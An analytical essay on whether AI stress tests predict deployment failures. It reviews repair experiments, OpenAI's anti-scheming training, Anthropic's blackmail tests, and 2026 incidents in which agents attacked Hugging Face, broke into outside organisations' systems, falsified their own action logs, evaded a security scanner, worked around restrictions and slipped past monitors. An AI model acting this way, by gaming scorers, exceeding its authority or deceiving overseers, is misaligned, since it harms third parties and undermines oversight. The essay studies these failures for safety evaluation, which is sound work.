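Any error in *d(s)* causes a proportional error in the number of failures attributed to that situation. If the stressed situation in the first example arises once in 1,000 turns instead of once in 100,000, it adds 30 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 0.3. For most constructed scenarios, nobody knows the frequency even to within a factor of 100.

Logs can at least provide an upper limit on how many failures a stress-tested situation adds in ordinary use. If a developer searches a million randomly chosen turns for the situation and finds no cases, it probably occurs in fewer than 3 turns per million. Even if the model failed every time, the situation would add no more than 0.3 failures per 100,000 turns. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing how the model behaves in the situation, as long as the search can reliably recognise it.

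A developer who can't estimate the probability of an exact prompt might instead weight broad categories, such as all requests about fraud, by how often they occur in ordinary use. This works only if the test prompts in a category cause failures about as often as real prompts in that category. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts don't meet that condition, because OpenAI picked prompts on which earlier models had failed. The two-million-fold difference between rewordings of one question shows how much prompts can vary even within a very narrow category.

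Conversion also fails when the test leaves out a situation that causes failures in ordinary use, because reweighting can't recover failures that never appeared in the test. For example, reweighting the shop's timeout-only test recovers only 20 of the 25 false confirmations per 100,000.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores a possible way round this. ARC ran small models on random inputs, fitted a distribution to their internal activations, and used its tail to estimate the chance of a given output without having to observe it. The outputs were single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The estimates were better than those from ordinary sampling but worse than those from importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that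 activations can violate the independence assumption behind such methods, which mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. For now, finding an actual example of the failure is still better when possible.

A test can include every situation and still mislead if a few results have enormous weights. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 test cases, of which 9,990 are timeouts and 10 are refund requests with a working tool. Each of the 10 refund requests has a weight of 100. There is a 99.5% chance that none of them fails, which gives an estimate of about 20 per 100,000. If one fails, the estimate jumps to about 1,020. The estimate is correct on average over many repeats of the whole test, but a shop that runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low, with error bars that are too small.

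Kim and colleagues prevent this by mixing in enough ordinary cases. If a tenth of the test runs come from the ordinary mix, no weight can exceed 10. Long responses are harder to handle because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original model makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely than the altered model does, the response has a weight of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by using the altered model for only the first part of a response, then switching back to the original. Feng and colleagues similarly let simulated cars depart from ordinary driving only at selected moments. Weights can grow much larger when an agent works for hundreds of turns.

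People can also change their behaviour in response to the system. In the first example, the stressed situation could be an attack that becomes popular. If it rose from one turn in 100,000 to one in 100, it would cause 300 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 0.3, which is more than all the ordinary failures combined. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt, or users who give a more capable model new kinds of work.

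For attackers, who can repeat a prompt until it works, the worst query matters more than the average. For ordinary users, a developer can keep the measured values of *f(s)* and recalculate the total whenever the logs show that *d(s)* has changed. Recalculating takes little work, but the measured values apply only until the developer changes the model.

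## Does repairing a failure found under stress repair ordinary failures?

Developers usually change a model after a stress test to repair the failures found. The repair can also test whether a failure under stress and a failure in ordinary use have the same cause. If they do, removing that cause should make both less common.

If a mechanism causes a share *v* of the failures in a test and a share *w* of those in ordinary use, a repair that prevents a fraction *e* of that mechanism's failures in both settings reduces total failures by a fraction *ev* in the test and *ew* in use. At the furniture shop, timeouts cause all the false refund confirmations in the timeout test and 80% of those among customers. The shop now makes the agent retry after a timeout, which prevents 90% of the false confirmations that timeouts cause. Failures fall by 90% in the test and by 72% among customers, from 25 to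 7 per 100,000 conversations. In the component with two failure mechanisms, by contrast, eliminating mechanism A would prevent 69% of the failures at 125 °C but only 9% of those in service.

### How a repair can mislead

False confirmations can become rarer in both the test and the shop even if their causes differ. If staff approve every message about a refund, for example, false confirmations will disappear in both, whatever caused them. The shop can check for this by also measuring a failure that the repair should not affect. The retry rule should not affect false confirmations when the tool works, so if those also become rarer, something else has changed.

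A repair can also fail to carry over even when both failures have the same cause. If the shop trains the agent on examples from the test, the agent may learn only to recognise the test, or to behave well in conversations that closely resemble it. The cause then remains, and the agent keeps failing with customers.

Ordinary failures are also rare enough that a real improvement can be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 25 to 7 at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 77,000 conversations with each version of the agent. To detect a fall from 25 to 22.5, it needs about 6 million with each. It should run the two versions at the same time on randomly assigned customers, because failure rates also change for other reasons.

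### Artificial and natural changes to photographs

Researchers ran such experiments earlier in image recognition. They found that classifiers made many more mistakes on photographs with added noise, blur or simulated fog, and they repaired the classifiers by training them on altered images, among other methods. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether the repaired classifiers also performed better on unaltered photographs that differed from their training data.

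They compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and 86 had a repair intended to make them more robust. The artificial conditions included adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of image corruption. The natural ones included neighbouring video frames and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had gathered earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

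A model that is better at ordinary photographs will usually be better at unusual ones too, which would make almost any improvement look like a successful repair. Taori and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a line to 78 standard models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. They defined effective robustness as

$$\rho = \text{acc}_2-\beta(\text{acc}_1),$$

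where acc<sub>1</sub> and acc<sub>2</sub> are the model's accuracy on the old and new photographs and *β* is the line's prediction. If the line predicts 70% and the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on blurred or brightened images were not substantially more robust on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Repairing the failure a stress test found therefore did not help much, even when the test predicted which models would do well.

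Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were exceptions, as they were also more consistent across neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. However, ResNet-50 models with this training were less accurate on the difficult frames than the same models without it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

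Training on much more data was the only repair that helped with several kinds of natural change, and it did not always work. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy lost on the new photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) later traced the much larger gains of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, mainly to the choice of training data. Changing the training data is a broad repair, like having staff approve every refund message, so its success is little evidence of whether artificial and natural failures share a cause.

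### Where the image repairs carried over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed the negative conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with these. They also tested repairs on artistic images, such as paintings and embroidery, and on photographs of shopfronts. The table gives error rates for a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with and without four repairs that alter its training images.

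| Repair | Ordinary photographs | Artistic images | Shopfronts in North America | Shopfronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix (mixed simple alterations) | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment (distortion by another network) | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

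The classifiers were trained only on North American shopfronts, and none of the repairs substantially reduced their errors on French ones. Style transfer and DeepAugment reduced errors on artistic images by about 6 points but increased errors on French shopfronts by more than 2. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error rate on artistic images to 53.2% but hardly changed the error rate on ordinary photographs, so general improvement cannot explain the gain on artistic images.

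Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that standard classifiers rely too heavily on texture, and that altering the training images reduces this reliance. This would explain why the repairs helped with blur and paintings but not with unfamiliar building styles. The pattern is decent evidence of a shared mechanism, since the repairs worked where relying less on texture should help and mostly failed elsewhere.

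The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Taori and colleagues averaged results across many corruptions and compared them with results on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that nobody had selected for blur or unusual texture. They also confirmed that AugMix and DeepAugment together gave substantial effective robustness on the artistic images. ImageNetV2 may also have been a poor example of natural change. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for biases in how its photographs were selected would shrink the loss of accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%.

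Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used repair to measure directly whether two failures are related. They trained two copies of a model, each on images with a different corruption, and tested how well each copy resisted the other's corruption. After doing this for 40 corruptions, they sorted the corruptions into six groups. Across 21 other models, robustness to two corruptions in the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions in different groups.

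A test that draws on more of these groups predicts natural robustness somewhat better. The average correlation with robustness on ObjectNet was 0.695 for tests with six corruptions from two groups, and 0.757 for tests with one corruption from each of the six groups. ObjectNet is a set of photos of objects taken from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting a trend, so these correlations are not comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found.

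Conditions that look alike to a person may not cause the same errors in a model. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues compared models that label the parts of street scenes. The correlation between performance in artificial snow and in real snow was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Performance in artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. These are comparisons between models, so they do not show that a repair for artificial snow would help in real snow.

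A repair that helps on both artificial and natural tests can still help more on the artificial ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that pretraining ResNet18, a small classifier, on other images raised its average score by about 19 points on datasets with controlled changes but by about 8 on real-world datasets.

A test can also exaggerate a repair if its cases were chosen because a particular model failed them. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly. Taori and colleagues found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. These models quickly closed the gap between the two tests, which existed largely because ImageNet-A was built from one older model's mistakes.

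### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

The best-known repair experiment on language models produced a large improvement in tests and a much smaller one in realistic chats. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reports that it worked with Apollo Research to measure covert actions by its models o3 and o4-mini. A covert action is one in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers then trained the models to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting, a method called deliberative alignment.

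To see whether the repair would generalise, different researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, independently of the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but rare serious failures remained.

OpenAI also used an internal evaluation called Chat Deception, which uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. In some, a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. On this evaluation, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2, compared with about 30 for covert actions. OpenAI cautions that the two reductions are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it does not fully understand why deception fell by a smaller factor.

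Perhaps only some of the deception in chats has the same cause as the covert actions in the tests. If the training removed 97% of the failures from that shared cause in both places and affected nothing else, the cause would account for about 57% of the deception in chats. The figures would also fit a single cause behind all the failures, which the training repaired less thoroughly in chats because the training tasks were more like the tests than like the chats.

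Evaluation awareness might also explain the reduction, since the models became more likely to recognise tests after the training. For greater awareness to explain the whole reduction in o3, the model would have to recognise at least 97% of the test runs after training, even if it never misbehaved in those runs. That is a high rate, but it is possible, given that GPT-5.2 later classified 99.99% of transcripts from scheming tests as tests when asked. Awareness might also explain only part of the reduction.

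Chat Deception cannot show how much the repair would help ordinary users either. Its 31.4% deception rate is far above the rates later measured in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2% of responses, so the evaluation seems to concentrate on conversations likely to produce deception. OpenAI's account does not include deception rates from live conversations before and after the training.

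Such a measurement should be possible. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from a US think tank, reports that OpenAI monitors GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deception in live use. A company could randomly assign users to a model with the anti-scheming training or to the same model without it, then count the deceptive responses in each group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card compares deception across models on representative prompts, but successive models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show the effect of a single repair.

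Comparing two models can still show that passing a test does not guarantee that the failure is fixed in deployment. GPT-5.4 passed all the Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but its failure rate in deployment was only about 14% lower than GPT-5.2's. Like ImageNet-A, the test consisted of cases that older models had got wrong, which may be why the improvement looked so complete.

### Repairs that fit the test too closely

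In Anthropic's work on the blackmail scenario, the choice of training data made a large difference. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the ethical reasons for the decision, and to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much of this data.

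The researchers achieved the same improvement with far fewer examples, which were also less similar to the original scenarios. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on imitations of the original scenarios. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such imitations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

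Kutasov and colleagues consider training on imitations of a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Their broader tests are a better check than repeating the blackmail scenario, but they don't measure behaviour in deployment. A comparison with real cases would have been difficult, because Anthropic reported with the original study that it knew of no such misbehaviour in real deployments.

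A repair can also remove a failure from standard tests but leave its cause in place. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained on insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers introduced the bad examples themselves, so they knew what had started the problem.

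One proposed repair is to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In GPT-4o, this kept misaligned answers to standard questions below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when the researchers told that model to answer inside a code template, 25% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% on standard questions and 43.3% with the template. Training on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also left misbehaviour that code-like prompts could trigger.

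In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, one of which was about being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

The number of ordinary failures left after such a repair would depend on how often users' requests resemble the bad examples. Programmers routinely ask for answers in code, but requests about fishing trips are probably rarer. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They note that the repairs often reduce the triggered misbehaviour too, so developers may still find them useful.

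Training a model on good examples can make it behave worse in the area they cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained four models on examples of good behaviour in particular areas, such as privacy, and misbehaviour rose in the matching area each time. Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved in 31.2% of privacy tests after training on good privacy examples. Broad alignment tests showed no large increase, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem and release the model.

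Repairs might carry over more easily between some behaviours than others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a benchmark of 37 behaviours and reports a statistical analysis that found one general factor in the scores. Self-preservation was the only behaviour on which models that scored better in general tended to score worse. The analysis compared models and did not test repairs. The paper leaves to future work whether progress in one category transfers to others, and whether the scores predict failures in deployment.

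### Raising the stress in steps

Testers can look for a change of mechanism without repairing anything. They start close to ordinary conditions, raise the stress a little at a time, and examine the failures at each level. If failures become more common but stay the same kind, the results are consistent with a single mechanism. If a new kind appears at a certain level, as it did in the engineers' test of light-emitting diodes, they should not use results above that level to predict ordinary failures.

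For the shop's agent, the first level might be a brief timeout, the second a longer one, and the third a long timeout with an angry customer. At the highest level, the agent would also read in its instructions that the shop may replace it. If the agent wrongly confirms refunds at every level but starts deleting its logs only at the last, the threat of replacement probably triggers the deletion through a different mechanism.

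Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* compares two such levels in a log-falsification test. GPT-5 was deceptive in 3.4% of runs when its instructions gave it a goal in mild terms, and in 21% when it was told that nothing else mattered. The stronger wording made deception more common, but two rates are not enough to tell whether the model falsified the logs for the same reason in both versions. To find out, testers would need more levels and a way to sort the failures by cause.

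They could also test a repair at each level of stress. Suppose the shop suspects that its agent overlooks the timeout message. It could make the message clearer and rerun the test at every level. If false confirmations fall by 90% at the lower levels but only by 10% at the highest, most of those at the highest level have a different cause, even though they look the same.

A smooth rise also doesn't reliably indicate a single mechanism. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers in the code template rose steadily with the share of insecure code in its training data. But for some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

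### Comparing activity inside the model

Testers with access to a model's activations can also check whether the same internal features are active in stressed and ordinary failures. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something the model represents, such as an error message or an intention to deceive. For the shop's agent, testers would collect false confirmations and correct replies from both the stress test and real conversations. They would find a pattern that separates false confirmations from correct replies in the test, then check whether it also separates them in real conversations.

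The correct replies are needed as a control because every false confirmation mentions a refund, so the agent will represent refunds in all of them. Even with this control, a shared pattern could be a consequence of the failure rather than its cause. The testers should therefore suppress the pattern while the agent runs. If stressed and ordinary failures both become less common and the agent otherwise works normally, that is much better evidence of a shared cause. If only the stressed failures become less common, the pattern may have more to do with the test conditions.

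Unlike the steering experiments described earlier, this comparison needs examples of the same failure from both stress tests and ordinary use. Collecting the ordinary examples could take a while, because at a rate of 25 false confirmations per 100,000 conversations, the shop would have to search about 800,000 conversations to find 200.

Written reasoning is easier to compare. OpenAI used it in the anti-scheming study to judge why models acted as they did, but warned that this works only if training has not created an incentive to hide it. A repair that penalised suspicious reasoning could make failures under stress and ordinary failures look alike by removing the evidence of their causes.

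## Which failures seen in stress tests have appeared in real use?

The most serious failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, when the models were not working for customers. They caused damage because the tests reached real computers. Counting them as deployment failures would overstate how well stress tests predict deployment, because it would compare test results with other test results.

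The table therefore sorts incidents by setting. Customer use and a developer's internal use both count as deployment, because people are relying on the model to do a job. Training doesn't count, and neither does a test that reaches real systems, whether by accident or on purpose.

| Setting | Incident | What went wrong | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use | Air Canada's chatbot (ruling in 2024) | Gave wrong advice about bereavement fares | None apparent |
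| Customer use | Deloitte Australia's report for the government (2025) | Cited works that do not exist and a made-up court quotation | None apparent |
| Internal use | OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Worked around restrictions | Finishing its task |
| Training | OpenAI's research models (May and June 2026) | Contacted one another and reached the internet without permission | Doing better on their tasks |
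| Test that reached real systems | OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Published results against its instructions | Following a benchmark's rules |
| Test that reached real systems | OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | Broke into the company Hugging Face | Passing the test |
| Test that reached real systems | Four Claude models (January to July 2026) | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Finding a hidden answer |
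| Test that reached real systems | Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute (July 2026) | Tried to attack a real software developer | Completing the exercise |

### Customer use and internal use

Pan and colleagues describe the two customer cases and class both mainly as technical faults, such as a model making an unsupported claim. Nobody had threatened either system or given it a reason to lie. These failures are much more like the most common ones in ChatGPT, such as fabricated facts and false claims to have finished work, than like blackmail.

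A more serious case occurred in internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use under monitoring. When it met a restriction, the model often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped. It failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed, and the company suspended access.

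Neither of OpenAI's two detailed examples clearly comes from its staff's everyday work. The first is from an internal evaluation in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted on GitHub. In the second, which OpenAI calls only "a scenario", the model evaded a security scanner to try to get other systems' private solutions to its problem, and told the user what it was doing.

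The examples from internal work are milder. After adding new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one replay, the model tried to access other employees' machines for no good reason. In another, it tried to clear a jam by stopping every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

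Models do exceed their authority in deployment. OpenAI had also found severe unwanted actions by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it monitored its staff's coding sessions. Tests may have missed the new model's failures partly because the tests were too short. In the GitHub case, a test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no breach.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. That is what should happen if the tests reproduce the causes of the failures. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time.

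### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. It used fewer safeguards than it does for customers and intended each agent to work alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

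Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that the agents behind the attack mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Many already had the answer to their task, or a way to get it, but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not found it by the intended method. They hoped records of other runs would show them how to fool the scorer. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were simply cheating by looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

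OpenAI still names looking up solutions as a primary driver. But it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer, which fits the other explanation better. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

Under both accounts, the agents were gaming the scorer, a failure that developers had been testing for well before July. The evidence about the agents' motives comes mostly from their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model directly. The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to sift the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

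### Four Claude models, several causes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and the company later found a fourth case. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

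The failures look alike, but further experiments by Anthropic suggest that they had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Researchers replayed the decision with small changes to what the model saw:

| What the researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
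|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice forbidding access | 23% |
| A firm instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated and published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine.

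The fourth model, an internal research version, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs. A single real incident can therefore make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it usually is.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, by contrast, the researchers had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. This was the test in which the model dismissed a real developer as simulated. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

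### What earlier tests had shown

Anthropic attributes its incidents to biased reasoning, like the motivated reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues described in Mythos 5, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulated business, justifying the practice after first describing it as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' credentials.

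The pre-release tests had therefore revealed the right kinds of failure, but not how severe they could become. None of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the program running the test tries to provoke misbehaviour. The company also does not know how often these conditions arise in deployment, so *d(s)* remains unknown even though the test is modelled on a real incident.

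Another new test gave models ordinary software and data work that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. Sonnet 4.6 was not involved in any of the four incidents, so the test's ranking matches the record poorly, though the reason may only be that Sonnet 4.6 was run less often in the misconfigured exercises.

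The causes are harder to compare. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, because a model that can succeed only by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked. OpenAI's own records are consistent with this suspicion. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and the training rewarded them.

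This is decent evidence that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but it doesn't establish what caused the real ones. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on. A version trained on more examples of respecting limits scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic had early versions of a few such training tasks when it was developing Mythos 5, but it released a version trained without them, which its staff found more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

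### Deception, coercion and sabotage

In the tests that attracted the most attention in 2025, models had a motive of their own, such as avoiding replacement. The motives in the 2026 incidents were narrower, even when the behaviour was similar.

Deception is the clearest example. At least 20% of the Hugging Face agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. This looks much like the tests in which models falsify logs, but in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and none mentioned fooling people. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

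A model that fakes records to get a good score still leaves its developer with false records, so the behaviour is not safe, whatever the reason for it. The reason does affect which fixes would work. Removing the impossible tasks, or telling agents how to stop safely, should help if agents fake records to pass, but would do little if they do it to avoid being switched off.

The closest thing to coercion in the table's incidents was pressure among the agents themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that pushed other agents to ruin their own chances on the test in order to gather information for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then did so after another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline. As the companies describe them, none of the incidents involved a threat against a person, and Anthropic knew of no real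 case when it published the blackmail study in 2025.

The damage in these incidents was mostly a side effect. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account while searching for its answer, and OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's own services until it failed. One case partly resembles the 2026 scenario in which a research agent secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Unlike the research agent, they were sabotaging an attack, and at least one announced its refusal on the message board.

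### What incident records leave out

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing both how many incidents happened and how many chances there were for them to happen. Pan and colleagues, who use incident reports only to classify causes, point out that collections of AI incidents rarely record the number of chances.

The break-in rate in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on the denominator. In July, Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 4 per 100,000. It later found one more and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. That lowered the rate to about 0.0015 per 100,000, nearly 3,000 times lower, for almost the same set of failures. Neither figure measures prevalence. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open connection and no permitted way to finish its task, which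 must be smaller than either total.

Failures in real use can also go unnoticed for months. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January case went undetected for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins either. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

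Automatic monitoring can miss the failures that matter most. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. After researchers removed the model's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, the monitor flagged about half. A model that hid its intentions on purpose might be even harder to catch, so the absence of covert sabotage from these records is weak evidence that it never happens.

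Ordinary failures are often missing from incident databases because people rarely report them. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses, and an incident database would probably contain none of those 259. Air Canada's mistake is on record because a passenger took the airline to a tribunal.

Counts of failures also depend on how collections divide and label events. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. It groups break-ins at three organisations together and classes them as an incident because the harm was real. That is reasonable for a record of harm, but counting entries would not show how many failures there were or whether they happened in deployment.

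The recorded cause of an incident may also change. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had decided that it had put too much trust in what Claude said it believed. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that investigators trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned repairs address its cause. METR's joint investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover either of these, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

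### Early warnings or ordinary mistakes?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. At both companies discussed here, OpenAI and Anthropic, small failures in training or tests came before large ones of a similar kind, which gives some support to this reading. In February, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" that did not exist in many of its tasks. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another in training on 12 May, about two months before the attack.

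The conditions behind the attacks are also more ordinary than a blackmail plot. Office work often includes tasks that nobody can finish because a file is missing or a supplier has closed its account. An agent that works for days will encounter more of these tasks than a chatbot that answers one question.

The evidence could also mean that common agent failures are more mundane than the tests suggest. The customer cases above involved a wrong fare and some invented references. The severe cases needed unusual conditions, including an instruction to hack something and safeguards the developer had switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

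That last result is good evidence that the raw test rates do not apply to ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring about agents that other companies build with their own software and instructions. In Anthropic's sandbox test, several models crossed boundaries during ordinary software work, which weakens the argument that the danger is confined to hacking exercises. On balance, the record supports the warnings about agents that exceed their authority or game a scorer. It offers much less support for the tests in which a model schemes to save itself, and it is not enough to determine how often any of this happens to customers.

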